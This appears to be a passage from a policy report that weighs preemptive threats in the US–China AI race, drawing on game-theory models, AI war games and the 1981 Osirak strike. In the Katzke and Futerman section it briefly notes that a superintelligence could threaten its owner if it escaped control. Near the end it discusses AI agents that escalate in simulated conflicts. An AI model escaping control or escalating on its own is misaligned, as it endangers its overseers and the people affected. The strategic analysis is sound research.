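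### When a threat prevents arming

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. Deterrence is therefore possible, because a threat can influence that choice.

The game has a target, which can arm, and a rival, which can attack it. In the AI case, the target is the follower and the rival is the leader. The follower first decides in secret whether to invest in new capabilities, which would arrive in the second period. If it invests, the leader may or may not detect this, but the leader never gets a false alarm. The leader then either attacks or proposes a division of the benefits, which the follower accepts or rejects by fighting. A follower that arms without being attacked gets better terms in the second period.

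Let *G* be the follower's gain from those better terms, *k* the cost of arming, *L* what the leader would lose by fighting instead of bargaining, and *p* the chance that the leader detects arming. There are four cases:

- If *G* is no more than *k*, arming doesn't pay. The follower stays unarmed with or without a threat.
- If *G* is more than *k* but no more than *L*, an attack would cost the leader more than the follower's new strength would. The threat is hollow and the follower arms.
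- If *G* is more than both *k* and *L*, but (1 − *p*)*G* is no more than *k*, the threat works. The leader would probably catch the follower, so the follower doesn't arm and the leader has no reason to attack.
- If *G* is more than both *k* and *L*, and (1 − *p*)*G* is also more than *k*, the follower sometimes arms in secret and the leader sometimes attacks without evidence.

A threat of preventive war therefore keeps the peace if arming is easy to see, but not if it is easy to hide. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to the invented values *G* = 0.4, *L* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1.

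| Chance of detecting arming | Follower arms | Leader attacks after detecting nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against an unarmed follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 69% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

The danger rises suddenly as detection gets worse. With a 75% chance of detection, the threat works perfectly, but at 70% it produces a 62% chance of war. Debs and Monteiro treat the chance of detection as fixed, but critics of a preemptive posture expect the threat to make followers more secretive. If they are right, a leader's threat could work at first and then fail because the follower has learned to hide.

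Supporters can point out that a threat reduces arming even when it doesn't always prevent it. If the leader had too much to lose from an attack to threaten one, the follower in this example would arm every time. But this result depends partly on the model's assumption that the follower arms only to get better terms, and never to protect itself from the leader's attack, which is the central motive in the security dilemma.

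The cost of arming matters as much as detection. An attacked follower in this game gets the same share it would have received unarmed, so it loses only its investment, *k*. If *k* fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the leader would need a 90% chance of detection to deter it, instead of 75%. An AI developer can earn back much of its investment through ordinary sales, which makes *k* small. An attack that also wiped out the follower's commercial revenue would be a stronger deterrent.

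For AI, the chance of detection is probably low and the threat of sabotage is probably not credible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military AI are closely mixed and often work identically. A leader that can count a follower's chips but not see what they are for will struggle to reach a 75% chance of detection, let alone 90%. And if Mazarr is right that neither Washington nor Beijing could credibly threaten to sabotage the other's AI on the necessary scale, detection hardly matters.

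Debs and Monteiro also extended the game over many periods and assumed that an attack would stop the follower from arming for only a limited time. The shorter the delay, the larger the yearly loss an attack must prevent to be worthwhile. With yearly periods and a discount factor δ of 0.9, that loss must exceed 10% of the cost of war if the attack disarms the follower permanently, 21% if it delays arming for five years, and 53% if it delays arming for one year. A developer that could restore its models from saved copies and resume work within months would be an even less attractive target.

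Repeated dealings don't guarantee peace either, even between very patient states. A patient follower wants larger concessions in return for staying unarmed, and larger concessions make it more tempting for the leader to attack instead.

### How enmity and information affect safety

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the follower chooses whether to arm but not how carefully. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between care and speed. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

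Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster assumes that the disaster would hurt them all equally.

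Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut corners if the first amount is larger, which happens if *es* is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader therefore chooses

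*s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

The leader can be more careful when its lead is larger relative to the enmity between teams. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the derivation shows that the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be here. A leader that raises its follower's enmity must therefore cut its own safety work to stay in front. If a threat raised that enmity by 20%, the capability gap would also have to grow by 20% for the leader to remain as careful as before.

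If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses

*s* = μ/(*ne*), or *s* = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

For two teams with μ = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Teams know all capabilities | Teams know no capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 67% | 50% |

A preemptive posture plausibly raises enmity, since a follower has more to fear from losing to a leader that suppresses its rivals. In both columns, the risk rises with enmity. But ignorance is safer than knowledge at every level of enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners, while teams that know nothing have to allow for being far ahead or far behind.

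This result counts against critics who list secrecy among the harms of a preemptive posture. If a threat raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 and also makes two open teams completely secretive, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 33%. It would rise only if enmity went above about 0.86. Real secrecy would be less complete, because a follower still knows its own progress and can read what an open leader publishes.

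*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for both to keep to a slower pace. The results differ because Armstrong's teams each make one choice and never cooperate, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms may be holding back together, and for that each needs to see that the other is still holding back. Secrecy could therefore calm an unrestrained race but would also make it harder to end one by agreement.

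The number of teams also matters, and the model gives some support for wanting fewer rivals. With full information and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with five teams and 42% with two. If a threat scared off three of the five teams but doubled the enmity between the remaining two, the chance would return to 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

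These results depend on a winner-takes-all race in which only the winning AI can cause a disaster. No team can sabotage another or raise more money in response to a threat.

### Games of racing and sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage in equilibrium.

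If that is right, a leader's rival wants to interfere even before the leader makes any threat. Root then added repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AI breakthrough, and found that each made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation became possible only when the model included accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. The original equilibrium depends on the saboteur losing little relative to what it gains. A victim that could identify the saboteur and retaliate severely might change that.

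Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave out sabotage and ask when two countries would race at all. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Racing is the best choice whatever the other side does if

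(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Otherwise the countries are in a coordination game. The outcome is stable if both stay at baseline or if both accelerate, and both countries would prefer the first.

Under this formula, a leader's threat to suppress everyone else after winning encourages racing, while a threat to sabotage only a country that accelerates can discourage it. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 15. The left side is 12, which is below *c*, so restraint is stable. The threat to suppress everyone else makes being second worse. If it lowers *B* to 20, the left side rises to 16 and both countries race. The threat of sabotage instead reduces the advantage of accelerating. If it raises *x* to 0.4, the left side is 8 even with *B* at 20, and restraint is stable again.

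Restraint is fragile even in the coordination game. In the model, one country's acceleration is enough to create the whole danger, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI and end the game. Unlike in Root's model, repetition can help sustain restraint, because a country that cheats loses its rival's future cooperation. But this punishment deters less as AGI gets closer, since there may be no next round, and it works only if the rival can detect cheating. The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks, so it fits a race between equals better than one with a clear leader.

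In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions, which are the usual reasons for racing, also make racing extremely dangerous. A state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might launch a limited attack on the rival's data centers and chip factories, and a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat other armies would threaten its owner if it escaped control.

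Katzke and Futerman list three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war: its adversaries don't grasp the importance of superintelligence, it keeps the project secret, or its adversaries think they can win. A preemptive posture undermines the first by drawing attention to the importance of AI and, if it works, the third by convincing followers that they cannot win. A follower with no hope of catching up has less reason to limit itself to racing and more reason to attack the leader's project.

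Fearon was skeptical of games like this one because he thought two states that wanted the same outcome, and lacked only confidence in each other, should be able to reach it by talking. They might still fail over AI, most likely because neither could verify what the other said. Katzke and Futerman consider verification feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" implies that it isn't feasible, which would make the trust dilemma much harder to escape.

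Trust matters only in some circumstances, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Their model has two states that either race, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology safe. What they do depends on the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The model has four regions:

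- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This region is largest when the states are nearly level.
- In Trust, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A threat probably makes losing the race worse, which in this model means a larger winner's advantage. In the simplest case, a state would certainly win by racing and certainly lose by pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.3, the state will race unless it considers catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. If the threat reduces the value of losing to 0, that threshold rises to 5.7. A government might realistically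 accept a 15% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

A leader that widened its lead by threatening the follower would move away from the near-parity that Roussel and colleagues associate with Preemption. It might end up in Subversion, where the leader can be careful but the follower still cuts corners. Whether the world would then be safer depends on how likely the follower is to win. The model also leaves out sabotage, so the leader cannot stop a follower that refuses to pause.

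### A worked calculation

None of these models measures a lead in months, but simple arithmetic shows how large a follower's reaction would have to be. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

The leader is 15 months from some AI capability, and the follower, at its present speed, is 24 months away. The lead is nine months. The leader then announces that it is ready to suppress rival projects. Extra money and urgency raise the follower's speed by a share *g*, while secrecy and dispersal cost it a share *h*. The follower now needs

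24 / [(1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)] months,

so the lead shrinks if (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1. In terms of the earlier formula, *d* − *a* − *c*, secrecy and dispersal add to *d*, the time the follower loses, and urgency adds to *a*, the time it gains.

If secrecy and dispersal cost the follower 15% of its speed, urgency has to add about 18% before the leader loses anything.

| Speed gained from urgency | Speed lost to secrecy and dispersal | Follower finishes in | Lead |
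|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | No threat | 24.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 10% | 15% | 25.7 months | 10.7 months |
| 18% | 15% | 24.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 30% | 15% | 21.7 months | 6.7 months |

A follower already working at full capacity might be unable to add another 18%, and the threat would then succeed, but one whose government had been treating AI as one industry among many might add it easily. The result depends more on which of these describes China than on any feature of the models.

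The table leaves out *c*, the time the leader loses. In the 10% case, the threat adds 1.7 months to the lead. If guarding against retaliation and diverting staff to sabotage slowed its work by 10%, the leader would need 16.7 months instead of 15, which would cancel the gain.

The effect of a threat also depends on when it is made. Moving people and equipment mostly delays the follower once, while urgency can speed up its work for years. Suppose the follower loses four months at the start and then works 30% faster. With 24 months of work left, it finishes 1.5 months earlier than it would have without the threat, but with 12 months left, it finishes 1.2 months later. On these assumptions, a threat made late in the race is more likely to protect the lead than one made early, though it leaves less time to negotiate.

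A follower can also gain speed by doing less safety work. If it spends 20% of its effort on safety, 80% goes into making its AI more capable. Cutting safety to 10% raises that share to 90%, and 90/80 is 1.125, so the follower gains 12.5% in speed without any new money. That covers most of the 18% it needs, and extra funding has to supply only about 4.6% more. With the safety cut alone, the lead would still grow to 10.1 months, but the follower would be more dangerous because it would be doing half as much safety work. If the follower combined the safety cut with a 30% increase from other sources, the lead would fall to 4.3 months.

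So far the leader has only made a threat. It might accept a smaller lead if the posture also gave it a real chance to attack. In the 30% case, the threat shortens its lead by 2.3 months. If there is a 20% chance that the leader eventually attacks, the attack must delay the follower by more than 11.5 months (2.3 / 0.2) to make up for this on average. The required delay rises to 23 months if the chance is 10% and falls to 4.6 months if it is 50%.

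Even if an attack met this standard, the leader would be gambling. Four times out of five there would be no attack, and the lead would be 6.7 months instead of nine. One time in five there would be an attack, and the lead would be about 18 months if the follower did not retaliate. A leader that needed eight months to make its own system safe would do better to say nothing.

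## War games and laboratory experiments

In a war game, people take the roles of governments or companies, face a crisis and decide what to do. Unlike the players in a mathematical model, they can misread each other, lose patience or think of a move nobody planned for. Their choices are evidence about human behavior, but the outcomes depend on the facilitator's judgment. If a team attacks a rival's data centers, for example, the facilitator might rule that the rival loses a year. War games are therefore better for learning whether followers hide, speed up or retaliate than for learning how long a lead lasts.

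### Responding to a rival's crash program

RAND runs tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. According to RAND, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a government response to some development in advanced AI. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Each run took two hours, and the runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

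Many of the scenarios have little to do with rival AI projects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption.

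Two Moonshots is much closer to the subject. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of the game, with about 80 participants in total if attendance was typical for RAND. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked Washington for direct support.

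Players often recommended investing in American AI companies and relaxing energy regulations for them. They also looked for ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. News of a Chinese crash program led players to propose a faster American one, much as the spiral model predicts, although the company's request for help also invited such proposals.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored countering Chinese progress or speeding up their own side's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

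Players' beliefs about what the first country to reach AGI would gain also affected how seriously they considered moves that could destabilize relations with China. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A threat issued that hastily is less likely to come with the assurances Schelling thought it needed, because those take time to work out and approve.

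These takeaways explain what moved players toward each course but don't count how many took it, so they don't show how often a leader would choose to disrupt a rival. They also can't show how the rival would respond, because all the players represented the American government and any Chinese reply would have had to come from the script.

### What trailing teams do

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, has separate players for the followers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

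The game usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A typical game outside a conference had 8 to 12 players. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit before seeing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions or research secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and whoever deploys it has to pass a safety check.

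In "quite a few" games, the runner-up, usually an alliance of a state and its companies, attacked the front-runner to stop it from reaching that level. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the project. When both governments mostly left their companies alone, American companies would pull ahead, often while neglecting safety, and China would sometimes respond with violence.

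Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute such attacks to fear of what the winner would do afterwards. They argue that the runner-up will probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protects other states' autonomy. Their experience made them more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

Both sides of the argument over preemptive postures can use this result. It supports the MAIM proponents' prediction that rivals will act to stop someone else from winning. It also suggests that a leader risks attack simply by being close to success, even if it has threatened no one. If so, followers are already afraid, and a threat may add less to their fear than critics suppose. But a leader that adopts a preemptive posture is announcing that it won't respect its rivals' autonomy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider an assurance of that respect critical. The games don't show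 how much the announcement would add to the danger.

Secrecy was also common. In most games, players used underhanded methods in private while criticizing others' conduct in public. A company might sign a treaty promising to finish its safety research before advancing further, then keep advancing in secret. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity defected. Followers in these games had reasons to hide their work that were unrelated to any declared threat, such as winning or avoiding theft, so a real follower's secrecy is weaker evidence about the effect of a leader's posture.

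When all research was public, the companies still almost always raced. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that teams have more reason to cut corners when they know they are close in capability, though the game provides no measured comparison with secret research.

In the games, states that built up military power seemed to be less destabilizing than those that built up the ability to attack computer networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this is because military buildups are public, while teams could often build cyber power in private. Players also seemed to feel that using cyber power broke fewer norms. Covert sabotage has the same attraction for a real leader considering preemption, since it looks less like war than a missile strike does. If the games are a guide, a hidden capacity for sabotage may alarm rivals more than a visible military one.

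### Who kept the lead

Late in the game, one alliance led in AI research while the other led in cyber power surprisingly often. The second alliance could then steal the first one's work, immediately changing the race. Companies and states sometimes pooled their cyber power to defend themselves, but an attacker with a lucky dice roll could still get through. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn.

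Attacks on supplies had less dramatic results. Cutting off chips generally slowed AI development without stopping it, and increased mistrust. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted toward Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, mainly because of the need for computing power. Chinese forces seized the chip factories, which set Western companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production.

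In the earlier formula, *d* − *a* − *c*, a stolen model adds to *a*, the time the follower gains, and a chip shortage can add to *c*, the time the leader loses. But the facilitators' rulings and the dice determined the size of both effects. The games are better evidence that players see theft and blockade as ways to catch up than that either would work. A leader estimating how much its posture will reduce its lead should at least include them, since a threatened follower can do more than work faster.

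### Care under pressure

In the 43 games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game, and many players had backgrounds that made them familiar with AI risk. Companies aiming for the most advanced AI tended to leave safety until the very end, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it.

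This looks like strong evidence that competition makes developers careless, but it is nearly useless for testing the narrower claim that threats do. If teams never delay even when nobody has threatened them, a threat can't make them delay less. To detect an effect, designers would need a finer measure, such as the share of research effort a team spends on safety each turn.

The evidence is better on what happens once fighting starts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved a game's outcome and generally made safe deployment less likely. It destroyed data centers, and developers lost skilled people and safety research. The survivors also had a strong reason to deploy quickly, before they knew what their rivals had left. If a leader expects to use its extra time for safety work, an open attack may therefore gain it that time but also damage the work.

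The rules had some influence on these results. Accumulating military, cyber or diplomatic power was one way for a state to win, so states accumulated it. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, so that players would take fast progress seriously, though later events made that pace look more realistic. Games also end, so a team that attacks or breaks a treaty in the closing minutes doesn't have to live with the consequences. Real governments would behave the same way only if they thought the arrival of very powerful AI would end the contest.

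The evidence also depends on the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They listed the patterns they remembered and then grouped them. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. This method can't support anything more precise than phrases such as "quite a few".

### Bargaining for money

Laboratory experiments give up realism for control. Volunteers play a simple game for cash, and the experimenter changes one feature at a time. Most of the relevant experiments test the commitment problem, which gives a leader its reason to attack a rising follower.

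In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had subjects repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Tingley's model predicts that when power is shifting, the more likely the two sides are to meet again, the more of the resource they will waste by failing to agree. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that repeated dealings encourage cooperation.

The earlier example of Fearon's model shows why. The leader gave next year's benefits 90% of the weight of this year's, and it did better by attacking. That 90% can also be read as the chance that the contest continues for another year. If the chance falls to 70%, the value of attacking falls from 5 to about 0.3, while taking everything this year is worth 1 even if the leader gets nothing afterwards. The leader therefore waits, because the future benefits of attacking are now too unlikely to justify it.

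As the model predicts, Tingley's subjects ended up with more wasteful outcomes when further play was more likely. The commitment problem thus arose among real people with money at stake, who could have ignored the logic or found a way around it. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, repeated rounds helped two equal countries restrain each other, but a long future can make restraint harder between a leader and a follower that is catching up.

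Random assignment makes laboratory experiments more convincing than war games. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, randomly assigned some subjects to conditions that create a commitment problem, so that they could estimate its effect on bargaining. In a war game, a team may attack simply because its members are more aggressive.

But a cash game about dividing a resource differs greatly from AI competition. The shift in strength is built into Tingley's experiment, whereas a real leader has to guess whether its follower is catching up. A real follower can also respond to a threat by hiding, moving its computers or cutting its safety budget. The experiments therefore test why a leader would want to act early, but not the four links of the argument that a preemptive posture backfires, which all concern how the follower responds.

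### Who plays China

Western players are least qualified to test the first of those links, which is about perception. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. Players were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that confidence was a sign of accuracy in any case. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

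Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. That may be accurate, but many players were recruited by word of mouth from circles concerned with AI risk, and they may have attributed their own priorities to Beijing. These people are also more likely than most officials to think that advanced AI will be decisive. In RAND's exercise, players' willingness to risk US-China stability depended on a similar belief, so games with such players may exaggerate how readily a trailing government would attack.

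A game with Chinese participants illustrates how Western players can miss the way China might interpret a move. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door simulation in the 2010s that he helped organize and the US military funded. During a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away to reassure Beijing. This deeply alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now harder to attack and ideally placed to launch combat operations.

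This is a single episode that didn't involve AI, but it supports Jervis's point that states underestimate how threatening they look, and its players didn't have to imagine the other side's fears. The Americans moved their carrier as a concession, but the move also made the carrier safer, and the Chinese took that protection as preparation for an attack. A leader that hardens its data centers while warning its rivals about theirs could easily get the same reaction. An all-American team playing China might have accepted the carrier's move as a concession.

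Some designers now use AI to play the adversary. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Such an agent may imitate Chinese hacking better than a congressional aide could. It is less clear that it could predict how Chinese leaders would react to a new kind of American threat, because its training material covers what China has planned and done under different conditions.

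### Testing a declared threat

Neither the Day After exercises nor Intelligence Rising compared a leader that declares a preemptive posture with one that doesn't while holding everything else fixed. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say how much of the followers' hiding, hurrying and attacking would be due to a declaration.

Such a test would need many runs. Suppose that followers hide their work in half of all games when the leader says nothing, and in 70% when it threatens them. Researchers would need roughly 90 games of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Six runs, as in Two Moonshots, would be far too few. Even if followers hid their work in three runs, and those were the three in which the leader made a threat, chance alone would produce that match one time in 20.

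At RAND's usual attendance, 180 games would take about 2,400 players, while a two-player format would need 360. RAND already has a two-player game, Breakwater (2026), about AI rivalry between the United States and China and the possibility of preventive attack. A purpose-built version could give some pairs a silent leader, some a leader that threatens, and some a leader that threatens but also promises to leave a compliant follower alone. The last group would test Schelling's claim that a threat fails without an assurance.

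More runs wouldn't fix every problem. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, games give players a strong bias toward action that doesn't exist in reality. A player who has set aside an afternoon for a crisis wants to do something, whereas a government can wait to see what happens after a threat. Players' backgrounds also introduce biases that are difficult to measure or control, according to the same article. Comparing threatened followers with unthreatened ones would remove some of this distortion, because both groups would share it, but the absolute rates of attack would still be too high.

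According to another War on the Rocks article, much of the value of a game that runs only once or twice lies in how and why players reached their decisions, which the discussion afterwards brings out. By that standard the existing games have been productive. They show that followers may attack because they fear what the winner would do later, and that leaders may act aggressively because they believe a first-mover advantage would last. An intelligence agency could look for both motives in a real government.

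AI players could make large samples easier to collect, since a computer can repeat a game thousands of times with one sentence changed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. An experimenter who found that AI followers were more aggressive after threats would have to determine whether the threats or some tendency of the model caused the aggression. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that no war game using language models should inform policy without an auditable case for its safety. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model's wording can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Human facilitators have some of the same power, but players can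 argue with them.

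## Nuclear programs that were bombed or sabotaged

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in states that had no nuclear weapons. These attacks are the closest historical record of how suppression affects a rival's pace and openness, and the governments involved, unlike players in a war game, had to live with their decisions.

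An attack may delay the target by destroying equipment or forcing it onto a harder technical route. It may change the target's resolve, which shows in the money, people and urgency the target then devotes to the program. It may also reduce visibility, meaning how much outsiders know about what the target has and where. In the earlier formula, *d* − *a* − *c*, delay adds to *d* and stronger resolve adds to *a*. Visibility isn't in the formula, but an attacker that loses it may be unable to attack again, or even to tell whether it needs to.

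### Israel's strike on Osirak

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, fearing that Israel had them. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Iraq later tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975, France instead agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor that was less efficient at making plutonium.

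In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions in France that damaged the core of Iraq's Osirak reactor before delivery. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980 and did only minor damage. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, which had never operated, in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made varied widely. An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so the figures Reiter collected imply the following times to make enough for one bomb if nobody had interfered.

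| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Iraq might have needed more plutonium than this, because it may not have been able to build such an advanced design. It would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the site, as well as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Reiter thinks they would have noticed and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

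### Whether the raid bought time

Western officials came to regard the raid as a success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, made the more modest claim that the raid had set Iraq back enough to leave Saddam Hussein without a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections ended the program.

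Jeremy Tamsett gave the most detailed defense of this view. Without the reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Tamsett argued that Iraq never overcame the supply and engineering problems of enrichment.

Reiter replies that the raid strengthened Iraq's resolve. Within months, Saddam released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, predicted in 1981 that the raid would make nuclear weapons more attractive across the Arab world.

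Iraq also hid the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which Iraq accepted inspections, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb.

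Iraq's program expanded its staff more than 17-fold and its funding 25-fold, which is strong evidence of resolve. But Iraq still had no bomb a decade later, so this kind of growth is a poor guide to how fast a program will progress. A leading AI project that sees a threatened rival double its budget shouldn't assume that the rival will work twice as fast.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes Braut-Hegghammer as calling Iraq's effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized".

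Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq intended before the raid. In Reiter's account, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Reiter's source for the order is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose honesty others have questioned. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate.

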